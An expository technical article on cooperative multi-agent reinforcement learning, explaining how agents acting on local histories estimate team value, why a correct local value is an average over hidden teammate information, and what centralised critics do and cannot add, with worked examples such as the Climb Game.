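# Predicting team value from local information: communication and decentralised execution in cooperative multi-agent learning

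## Teams that learn together and act apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment and receive a single shared reward. Each agent usually has to act on its own observations alone. A delivery robot observes its own battery and the corridor around it, and a network router observes the number of packets in its own queue, but the reward depends on all the robots or all the routers. How much an agent can correctly predict about the team's future reward depends a good deal on which quantity it has to estimate, what information the agents share, and when they share it.

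### Two robots and three bins

*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) uses the example of robots clearing rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes more than one. A robot cannot see bins in distant rooms or other robots outside its sensor range, and it does not have the other robots' observations.

In a simplified version, robots A and B are in separate rooms. Each room has a small bin that is full or empty with equal probability, and each robot sees only the bin in its own room. A full large bin stands in the hall between the rooms. Each robot chooses once whether to deal with its small bin or go to the hall. Emptying a full small bin earns the team 2 points. Lifting the large bin earns 6 but requires both robots.

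The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states, where a state $s$ describes the whole environment at one moment (which bins are full, where the robots stand), and a distribution $b_0$ over starting states;
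- a set of actions for each agent, with one action from each making up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that the joint action moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function $P(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ for the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o} = \langle o_1, \dots, o_n \rangle$ once $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$;
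- a horizon $H$, the number of steps, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward $k$ steps away to $\gamma^k$ of its size.

The problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and decentralised because each agent has its own observations. Finding the best solution is far harder than with a single agent.

A single observation seldom tells an agent enough, so it keeps a record. Agent $i$'s local history at step $t$, written $h_{i,t}$, is everything it has observed and done so far. It begins with the agent's first observation, and every step adds the action the agent took and the observation that followed.

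The local histories of all the agents together form the joint history $\mathbf{h}_t$. A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action at each local history, and the team's joint policy is the product

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Formally, "acting apart" means that the joint policy is a product of factors, each of which depends on only one agent's history. Some researchers simplify further and let the policy depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones with memory.

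An agent's local history can leave the state uncertain for two reasons. First, the agent lacks information that other agents hold. Second, as Oliehoek and Amato point out, the joint observations would in general still leave the true state uncertain even if the agents shared everything instantly and with no penalty. Sensors are noisy, and there may be a bin that no robot is near. A value estimate based on the joint history therefore need not agree with one based on the state.

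### Values, and how agents learn them

The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, $G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$. A value function gives its expectation. There are two common forms:

$$V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h}], \qquad Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a}]$$

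The first assumes that the team follows its policy $\pi$ from now on. The second lets the team take some joint action $\mathbf{a}$ first and follow $\pi$ afterwards. This second quantity is the team value. For policies that pick one definite action, $\mathbf{a} = \pi(\mathbf{h})$, the value function satisfies a recursion:

$$V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h}) \Big[ R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \sum_{\mathbf{o}} P(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')\, V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o}) \Big]$$

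The outer sum averages over the states the environment could be in, given the joint history. The brackets contain the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the longer history $\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}\mathbf{o}$, averaged over the possible next states and what the agents might observe there.

A learning algorithm does not normally have these probabilities. It works from samples, and the usual way is temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate by means of the next estimate. After one step the algorithm computes the error

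$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(\mathbf{h}_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(\mathbf{h}_t)$$

and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, $\hat{V}(\mathbf{h}_t) \leftarrow \hat{V}(\mathbf{h}_t) + \alpha \delta_t$. Say the current estimate is 4, the team earns 1, the next estimate is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The error is $1 + 4.5 - 4 = 1.5$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 4.15. Q-learning does the same for action values, with the value of the best next action in place of $\hat{V}(\mathbf{h}_{t+1})$.

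Actor-critic methods learn two things side by side. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters $\psi$. The critic is the value estimate. After each step the algorithm updates the actor by

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \gamma^t \delta_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t),$$

which makes the action just taken more probable if things went better than the critic predicted, and less probable if they went worse. An algorithm could use the actual return instead and do without a critic, but then it has to wait for the end of the episode, and returns vary a lot from one episode to the next.

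None of these updates needs the joint history. If $h_i$ replaces $\mathbf{h}$, they run on one agent's data but estimate a different quantity. The actor and the critic can also have different inputs. An actor that will have to work from $h_i$ alone can learn from a critic with access to everything, as long as the critic is needed only during training.

### Who sees what, and when

Amato distinguishes the agents from the algorithm that trains them because the two can have different information. For instance, the algorithm needs rewards, but a trained agent can act without them. The three regimes of multi-agent learning can then be defined by the information the agents and the algorithm each receive at every step.

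| Regime | What each agent's action can depend on | What the learning algorithm sees |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | The joint history $\mathbf{h}$ | $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{o}$ and the reward $r$ |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution (CTDE) | The local history $h_i$ | $\mathbf{h}$, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{o}$, $r$ and possibly the state $s$ |
| Decentralised training and execution | The local history $h_i$ | $h_i$, $a_i$, $o_i$ and $r$ |

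Fully centralised control treats the team as one big agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, controlled all its units this way. The drawback is that the number of joint actions and observations grows quickly with team size. Four agents with four actions and five possible observations each already have 256 joint actions and 625 joint observations per step.

One also cannot simply train a central controller and then give each agent its part, because the controller's choice for robot A may depend on what robot B saw. Amato calculates that, for the same four agents over ten steps, the number of decentralised joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of centralised policies has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ digits. Most of the centralised policies have no decentralised equivalent.

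Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common regime. It suits problems where the agents learn in one place and work in another. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced a widely used benchmark in which a separate agent controls each unit, explains that an algorithm training in a simulator or laboratory can usually use all the agents' histories and the global state. Each learned policy still receives only its own agent's history. Most CTDE methods either train local policies with a centralised critic or build the team value from one local function per agent.

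Amato notes that nobody seems to have formally defined CTDE. He applies the term to any method that learns with information or coordination that is unavailable at execution.

The framework also applies to teams of language models. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) treats the prompt a model receives as its observation and the complete response as its action. A centralised critic estimates the team value during training, and afterwards each model responds based on its own history.

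Fully decentralised learning makes the fewest assumptions. Each agent can use any single-agent method and treat the other agents as part of the environment. This approach is the only option when there is no separate training phase and the agents have to learn while carrying out the task.

In plain CTDE, agents exchange nothing after training. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) contrasts this with communication, which also lets agents broadcast information during execution. Such a team is still decentralised because each agent sends its own messages, no central unit observes everything, and whatever an agent receives becomes part of its local history.

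Teams often use local execution, even though a controller with all the information could do better, because sending that information would take too much bandwidth or energy. Oliehoek and Amato mention robots whose constant communication would overload the office wireless network and drain their batteries, and teams of robots with too little bandwidth to transmit video from many cameras. In a communication network, coordination messages take up space on the same channel that the routers manage. Traffic lights that decide locally also avoid a central point of failure.

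Delay is another reason to avoid central control. Matarić (1997), working with groups of physical robots, observed that a central controller must keep up-to-date information about the entire group, optimise over the global state and send out commands. Typically the information is unavailable and the computation is too slow for real time. Privacy can be a further reason when agents belong to different owners. For language models, Chen and colleagues cite the benefits of reasoning in parallel and putting less text into each model's context, which can hold only a limited amount at once.

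### Four things a team can share

"Sharing" covers several things in this literature, and a result about one may have little bearing on another. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to separate them, using simulated hunters that learned to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. The hunters could exchange sensations, actions or rewards as they occurred, records of whole episodes, or learned policies. A slightly different division, into observations, messages, parameters and rewards, is more useful for questions about value.

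Agents can share observations or have access to the state itself. In one of Tan's experiments, a scout that could not catch anything reported its moves and sightings to a hunter, which then needed fewer steps to reach the prey. The benefit grew with the scout's range of vision. But when two hunters scouted for each other with the shortest range tested, sharing made training worse, because a short-sighted hunter could not stay with the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

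A message is anything agents send one another while they act. It can be an intention, a request, an estimate, or a string of numbers that the agents learned to use during training. It can also contain a raw observation, in which case messaging is another way to share observations.

Agents that share parameters, the weights of the networks that compute policies or values, train one network on everybody's data. Each agent then runs the network on its own history, so two agents with the same weights can still behave differently. Amato classes this as a form of CTDE because the common network is a centralised component, but agents don't need to exchange observations at execution. Tan found that hunters who averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps learned faster than independent ones. Both groups reached the same final performance, which suggests that pooling learned policies does not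 make up for missing observations.

All agents in a Dec-POMDP share the same reward by definition, so even an isolated learner's reward depends on what its teammates did, although it never observes them. Outside the model, designers can choose whether agents share rewards, and Matarić's robot experiments show that this choice can be separate from whether they share observations. Two robots had to push a box too large for either to push alone, and neither could sense the other robot or the orientation of the box. They pooled their sensor readings by radio, and both learned the intended policy in over 85% of trials, in 7.3 minutes on average.

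In a second experiment, four robots collected pucks. Each broadcast its current behaviour and reward to nearby robots, but not its sensor readings, so that a robot that gave way to another got some of the credit. All four learned to give way and to report finds in over 90% of trials. The separation is not complete, because robots that report a find also share information about where the pucks are.

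The phrase "without sharing state" rules out only the sharing of observations and state. Agents may still train a single network for the whole team, send messages that do not simply encode their observations, and learn from a common reward.

### What there is to predict

Under that restriction, what can an agent correctly predict about the value of its team's situation? This question can be read in three ways, which the two robots illustrate. Suppose A's small bin is full, and B follows a fixed rule of emptying its own bin if it is full and otherwise going to the hall. A cannot see B's bin. The team's reward is then as follows.

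| | B's bin is full | B's bin is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A empties its own bin | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A goes to the hall | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Agent A might need to predict the average team value, shown in the last column. It can learn the two numbers in that column from its own experience, without information from B, as long as B keeps to its rule and the bins fill as often as before.

If A goes to the hall, the team earns either 2 or 6, never their average of 4. More training on A's own observations will not reveal which value applies in the present situation. To predict it, A needs information that depends on B's bin.

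Or A might only need to rank its own actions correctly, so that it picks the one that is better for the team in the current situation. Going to the hall has the higher average reward, but it is the wrong choice whenever B's bin is full. If the reward for the large bin is 1 point instead of 6, staying put is better whatever is in B's bin. The team then earns 4 points rather than 2 if B's bin is full, and 2 rather than 1 if it is empty. A now ranks its actions correctly every time, even though it can't tell whether the team will earn 4 points or 2.

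Methods that build the team value from local functions take advantage of this. Amato remarks that in the simplest method, which adds the local functions together, each function is strictly speaking a utility and need not estimate any particular return.

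## A local value is an average over what the agent cannot see

Robot A's two averages, 3 points for emptying its own full bin and 4 for going to the hall, are local values because A can compute them from its own information and action alone. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a correct local value is always an average of this kind, for any number of agents and any task length.

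### The identity

$$Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a} \mid h_i, a_i}\big[ Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \big]$$

The left side is the return the whole team can expect when agent $i$ has local history $h_i$ and takes action $a_i$, with everyone following the joint policy $\pi$. The brackets on the right contain the team value. The subscript means that the average runs over all joint histories and joint actions that include $h_i$ and $a_i$, each weighted by its probability given those two. With $-i$ standing for all the agents except $i$, the weights are

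$$Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{h_{-i}} P^{\pi}(h_{-i} \mid h_i) \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)\Big]\, Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}).$$

The first factor is the probability that the teammates have the histories $h_{-i}$, and the product is the probability that they then choose the actions $a_{-i}$. The action $a_i$ does not appear in the first factor because agent $i$ chose it from $h_i$ alone, so it adds no information about what the others have seen. For robot A in the hall, the sum is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 4$.

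We can group the occasions on which agent $i$ has history $h_i$ and takes $a_i$ by what its teammates have seen and are doing. The mean return within each group is the team value for that group. The local value is the mean return over all these occasions, so it is the average of the team values, weighted by how often each group occurs.

Lyu and colleagues take a longer route, through the recursion that a temporal-difference learner relies on:

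$$Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i) = R_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{o_i \mid h_i, a_i}\Big[\sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i a_i o_i)\, Q_i^{\pi}(h_i a_i o_i, a_i')\Big]$$

Here $R_i^{\pi}$ is the immediate team reward, averaged over the state and the teammates' actions. Substituting the average team value for $Q_i^{\pi}$ on the right side gives the average of the team value's recursion, because averaging over agent $i$'s next observation and action, and then over everything still hidden, is the same as averaging over the whole next step at once. The result is the average team value again, so it solves the equation. It is the only solution, because applying the right side to two different functions reduces the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma < 1$ times its previous size, while applying it to two solutions would leave the gap unchanged.

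*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier version of this result for learning. An agent's own updates converge to this average if the policies stay fixed, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and every combination of history and action keeps occurring. The agent needs no model of its teammates, but it needs its whole history, because a temporal-difference learner that discards part of it can converge to a different value.

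The hidden histories can also belong to agents that are not being trained. McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study groups of learning agents that must work with unfamiliar agents whose policies are fixed but possibly unknown. They use the same identity, but replace $h_i$ with the learners' pooled histories and average over the unfamiliar agents' histories. Agents that have shared some of their data have less to average over. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) considers two agents and separates the history both have from the part each has not shared, so an agent only has to consider what its teammate's unshared part might contain.

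### What more training cannot remove

A local value can be right on average and wrong in every actual situation, as robot A's 4 for the hall is. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, separates the variation an agent can predict from the variation it can't. With the policies fixed, the team value varies over the situations that come up as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\big]$$

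The first term on the right is the variation in the local value across local situations, which agent $i$ can predict. The second is the average spread that remains in the team value once $h_i$ and $a_i$ are known.

Suppose robot A always stays in its room, while B keeps to its original rule. Depending on the two bins, the team earns 4, 2, 2 or 0 points with equal probability, so the variance is 2. A's local value is 3 when its own bin is full and 1 when it is empty, which gives a variance of 1. The remaining 1 comes from B's bin, which A cannot see, so A can predict half the variance. If A always goes to the hall instead, its own bin makes no difference, and A's local value is 4 whatever it sees. The variance of the team's points is also 4, and A can predict none of it.

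No learner can get below the second term. Let $f$ be any estimate that depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$. Its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q^{\pi} - f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q^{\pi} \mid h_i, a_i)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i^{\pi} - f)^2\big].$$

There is no cross term because, by the identity, $Q^{\pi} - Q_i^{\pi}$ averages to zero in every local situation. More data or a larger network can shrink only the last term, which reaches zero when $f$ is the local value. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), on route planning for many robots, has a similar result for actions. Agents that choose independently may fail to reproduce an expert's joint behaviour even if each has learned its own part perfectly. The paper calls this gap "an irreducible error rather than imperfect learning".

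*Position* (2026), which argues for coordinating teams after training, gives a sequential example. Four agents must take different lanes, and the correct assignment changes every 25 steps of a 200-step episode. None of the agents can observe the assignment, so fully trained policies cannot recover from a change. Teams did better in all tested configurations with a coordinator that observed the assignment and periodically sent each agent its lane, even when it sent messages infrequently.

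Pooling the histories would remove the part of the second term that comes from what the teammates have seen. If the teammates choose their actions at random, some spread can remain until agent $i$ also knows which actions they chose. Even then the return would be uncertain, because the team value is itself an average over hidden states and future chance events.

Lyu and colleagues (2024) trace the leftover variance to two sources, the teammates' actions and the teammates' observations. Their Morning Game isolates the effect of actions. One agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent picks at random, cereal has a local value of 1.5, but the team gets either 3 or 0, a variance of 2.25. Neither agent has private observations, so the uncertainty comes entirely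 from the partner's random choice and would disappear if the partner always chose milk.

Their Guess Game adds private observations. Each agent sees a random bit and tries to match the other's bit with its action. The team earns 10 if both succeed, loses 10 if both fail, and otherwise gets 0. The local value is 0 for every guess, and the variance of the team's reward is 50. The 2021 version adds a third action that earns a guaranteed 5 if both agents choose it. This is the best the agents can do without sharing their bits, although a controller that saw both bits would earn 10 every time. Correct averages lead to the best decentralised choice, but the team still earns 5 points less than it would with full information.

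The leftover variance also matters for training. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the law of total variance to compare the noise in policy updates from centralised and decomposed value estimates.

### A game with two bits

A simpler game lets us vary how much an agent knows. Agents 1 and 2 each see their own bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Agent 1 then chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns $r$ if the choice matches agent 2's bit and loses $r$ otherwise. This is a one-sided form of a 2021 thought experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which the bits are independent.

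With independent bits, the team value is equally likely to be $r$ or $-r$ whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1's local value is therefore $\tfrac12 r - \tfrac12 r = 0$, which is the correct average but gives no information about which outcome will occur. The square of the team value is always $r^2$, so the unexplained variance is $r^2 - 0^2 = r^2$.

Now let the bits agree with probability $p$. Copying its own bit earns agent 1's team

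$$p\,r - (1-p)\,r = (2p-1)\,r$$

on average, and leaves a variance of

$$r^2 - (2p-1)^2 r^2 = 4p(1-p)\,r^2.$$

At $p = 0.9$, the local value of copying is $0.8r$ and the unexplained variance is $0.36r^2$. Doing the opposite has a local value of $-0.8r$ and the same unexplained variance. If agent 1 tries both actions equally often, it can predict $0.64r^2$ of the total variance of $r^2$, and the remaining $0.36r^2$ is unexplained.

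Suppose the bits are independent again, but agent 2 sends a one-bit message that matches its bit 90% of the time. The message becomes part of agent 1's local history. Following it is worth $0.8r$ and leaves $0.36r^2$, as before. The value depends only on how well agent 1's information predicts the hidden bit, so correlation can replace communication. In longer tasks, an agent's memory of earlier steps can sometimes replace communication too.

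| What agent 1 can use | Average value of its best choice | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | $0$ | $r^2$ |
| Its own bit, which agrees 90% of the time | $0.8r$ | $0.36r^2$ |
| A message that is right 90% of the time | $0.8r$ | $0.36r^2$ |
| Both, with independent errors | $0.8r$ | about $0.22r^2$ |
| A message that is always right | $r$ | $0$ |

In the fourth row, the two clues agree 82% of the time, and when they do, they are right with probability $0.81/0.82$, or about 99%. Agent 1 then expects about $0.98r$. In the other 18% of cases, the clues cancel out and either choice is worth 0. The average is $0.82 \times 0.976r = 0.8r$, the same as with one clue. The second clue makes agent 1 better at predicting how well the team will do, because agent 1 can now tell when its choice is likely to be right and when it is only guessing. But the second clue never gives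 agent 1 a reason to choose differently from what the first clue suggested, so the team earns no more.

### Why a correct average goes out of date

All these averages assume that the teammates' policies stay fixed. In the identity, these policies determine what the teammates do now, affect which histories the teammates are likely to have, and shape the future rewards inside $Q^{\pi}$.

Only the first of these matters in the robots' one-step problem, and it is enough to reverse A's ranking. If B starts always tending its own bin, while the bins and A's policy stay the same, A will be alone whenever it goes to the hall. That is worth 2 or 0 to the team, so the hall's local value falls from 4 to 1. Emptying A's full bin is still worth 3 on average, so it is now the better choice.

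Researchers call this the moving target problem, a name that *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) traces to Tuyls and Weiss. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the problem invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms, because an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the environment stay the same. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating teammates as part of the environment is exact if their policies are frozen but fails when they are learning too. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger the less agents know about each other's policies.

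In a one-step problem, there is a simple limit on how far the target can move. If the probability of any hidden event changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the local value changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the highest and lowest team values in the average. B's new rule makes a difference only when its bin is empty, so $\varepsilon$ is one half, and the team values for the hall range from 0 to 6. The limit is therefore 3, and the value fell by exactly that much. In longer tasks, the changes can add up over time. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) derives a bound for that case on how much a policy change by one group of agents can alter the other agents' objectives.

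A learner also takes time to catch up. If A updates its estimate for the hall with a step size of 0.1, the expected estimate after $n$ more visits is $1 + 3 \times 0.9^n$. This takes four visits to drop below 3, and until then A keeps making the wrong choice. B may have changed its policy again by that time. When estimates build on estimates for later steps, as in temporal-difference learning, errors in old estimates carry over into new ones. Lyu and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that these errors can compound and destabilise learning, and that centralised critics are affected too because they also estimate values under the current policies.

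Making agents cautious about uncertain partners can backfire. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) found that aversion to risky returns made cooperation less stable in coordination games, because the cooperative action has high variance. In the robot example, under B's original rule, the hall has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, while staying has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. If A subtracts more than a third of a point per unit of variance, it stays in its room, and the team gives up the option with the higher average. The paper recommends targeting the variance that partners cause in the policy updates, rather than the variance in returns.

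*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a scheme in which agents take turns learning while the others hold their policies fixed. This gives each learner a stable average to estimate, but training is slow because only one agent learns at a time. The paper instead proposes a compromise in which all the agents learn at once, at different rates.

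## What a centralised critic adds, and what it cannot add

A local value is hard to keep up to date while teammates are still learning. One common remedy is a centralised critic, which during training estimates the team value from the joint history, the state or both.

### How one critic trains several actors

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Each agent $i$ draws an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, using only its own history.
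2. The environment produces a team reward and new observations. The learning algorithm records them together with the joint history, the joint action and, if a simulator makes it available, the state.
3. The algorithm corrects the critic by temporal-difference learning.
4. For each agent, the algorithm takes the critic's value for what the whole team just did and changes that agent's parameters $\psi_i$ in the direction $\hat{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$.

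The gradient in step 4 points in the direction that makes $a_i$ more probable at $h_i$, and it depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. Anything the critic has learned from the teammates' data reaches the agent as a single number that sets the size and sign of the step.

Two methods from 2017 and 2018 made this design popular. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), by Foerster and colleagues, trains all the actors with one central critic, usually based on the state. It also subtracts a baseline, which is the value the team could have expected if agent $i$ had drawn its action afresh while everyone else did the same as before:

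$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, \langle a_i', a_{-i} \rangle)$$

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), by Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent its own central critic, which allows for agents whose interests partly conflict. MAPPO, which followed in 2022, applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change a policy. Its critic takes both history and state as input. Independent PPO is the same algorithm with a local critic for each agent.

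Researchers credited central critics with better coordination, faster and more stable training, and lower variance. Lyu and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that nobody had proved these benefits or compared the leading methods with versions that used local critics.

### Four critics

Lyu and colleagues (2024) compare four critics that all estimate the whole team's return and differ only in the information they use.

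| Critic | Value it estimates | What it averages over, besides future chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Local history | $Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i)$ | The state, and the teammates' histories and actions |
| Joint history | $Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ | The state |
| State | $Q^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a})$ | The histories with which the team might have reached the state |
| History and state | $Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ | Nothing |

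The state critic needs a more careful definition than the others. The agents choose their actions from histories, so what they do in a given state depends on how and when they got there, and "the probability of $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$" has no single meaning. Lyu and colleagues replace it with $\rho(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$, the share of visits to $s$, discounted by time, on which the team takes $\mathbf{a}$. The state value then solves

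$$Q^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \rho(\mathbf{a}' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s', \mathbf{a}').$$

### Why the average update is the same

Suppose that the critics are accurate, meaning that each has converged to the value in the table for the current policies. Leaving out a positive constant, the expected update that agent $i$ receives from the joint-history critic is

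$$g_{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}}\big[ Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \big].$$

We can take this average in two stages, first over everything agent $i$ cannot observe and then over its own histories and actions. The gradient stays constant during the first stage, so it moves outside the inner average:

$$g_{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbb{E}_{h_i, a_i}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a} \mid h_i, a_i}\big[ Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \big]\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \Big]$$

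The inner average is the local value, by the identity in the previous section. Therefore

$$g_{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbb{E}_{h_i, a_i}\big[ Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \big],$$

which is exactly the expected update from a local critic.

A local critic averages over the teammates while learning the value, whereas with a central critic the averaging happens across the actor's updates. One benefit is that a central critic will not push the agents towards joint behaviour that only a central controller could carry out. But it also means that, with accurate critics, centralising the critic does not further encourage cooperation.

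### The Climb Game

The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows the consequence in a single step. Two agents each choose one of three actions without any observations, and the team receives the following reward.

| | Agent 1 plays $u_1$ | Agent 1 plays $u_2$ | Agent 1 plays $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays $u_1$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays $u_2$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
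| Agent 2 plays $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but an agent that tries $u_1$ alone risks a loss of 30. Say both agents start by choosing at random. Agent 1's local values are then

$$Q_1(u_1) = \frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} \approx -6.3, \qquad Q_1(u_2) = \frac{-30 + 7 + 0}{3} \approx -7.7, \qquad Q_1(u_3) = \frac{0 + 6 + 5}{3} \approx 3.7.$$

For agent 2, the corresponding values are about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore shift towards the safe action $u_3$, which gives each even less reason to try $u_1$. Researchers call this a shadowed equilibrium because the partner's current behaviour hides the value of the good action.

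A central critic can learn the whole table, including the 11. When both agents play $u_1$, it pushes agent 1 strongly towards that action. But when agent 1 plays $u_1$, agent 2 plays $u_2$ a third of the time, and the critic's value is −30. Another third of the time the value is 0. These values average to the same −6.3. COMA's baseline shifts the averages for the three actions to about −2.9, −4.2 and 7.1, so $u_3$ is still the only action that becomes more probable.

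If agent 2 divides its remaining choices equally between $u_2$ and $u_3$, it would have to play $u_1$ about 65% of the time before agent 1 preferred $u_1$. The critic has the information that would justify switching to $u_1$, but step 4 offers no way to tell agent 1 that its partner would switch too.

Over 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that with either kind of critic, both agents settled on $u_3$, for a reward of 5. A central controller, which chooses both actions together, always found the reward of 11. In principle, the agents could still improve a little from $u_3$. If agent 2 moved to $u_2$, the reward would rise to 6, and if agent 1 then followed, it would rise to 7. By that stage they probably try other actions too rarely to discover this, and it would not lead them to 11 anyway.

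### Why the central critic's updates are noisier

The two critics have the same average update, so any difference in variance comes from how far individual updates spread around it. Lyu and colleagues show that, again up to a positive constant, the joint-history critic adds

$$\mathbb{E}_{h_i, a_i}\Big[ \mathrm{Var}\big(Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_i\, (\nabla \log \pi_i)^{\top} \Big]$$

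to the covariance matrix of the updates. The variance inside the brackets is the part of the team value that agent $i$ cannot predict. It multiplies a matrix with no negative entries on its diagonal, so the central critic can never make the update less noisy in any parameter, and usually makes it noisier.

In the Climb Game, a converged local critic assigns −6.3 every time agent 1 plays $u_1$ against a random partner. A central critic assigns 11, −30 or 0, depending on the partner's action. The variance of these values is about 300, compared with only about 7 for $u_3$. Training the critic for longer doesn't reduce this variance, because each value is correct for its pair of actions. In an experiment with the breakfast game from the previous section, the values used to update the cereal action kept varying in this way long after the central critic had learned the rewards.

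The central critic's more precise values make the updates noisier because the actor cannot use the precision. The actor assigns $u_1$ the same probability whatever agent 2 is about to do, but the critic keeps pushing that probability up and down in response to things the actor can't observe.

### Why the state alone can mislead

A state critic has a more serious problem, which is that its updates can be wrong on average. They are correct if averaging the state values over the possible states gives the history value:

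$$Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q^{\pi}(s, \mathbf{a})$$

The equation can fail when two joint histories give the same probabilities over states but lead the agents' policies to act differently afterwards. The two histories can then have different values. When they do, the equation must be wrong for at least one of them, because its right side is the same for both.

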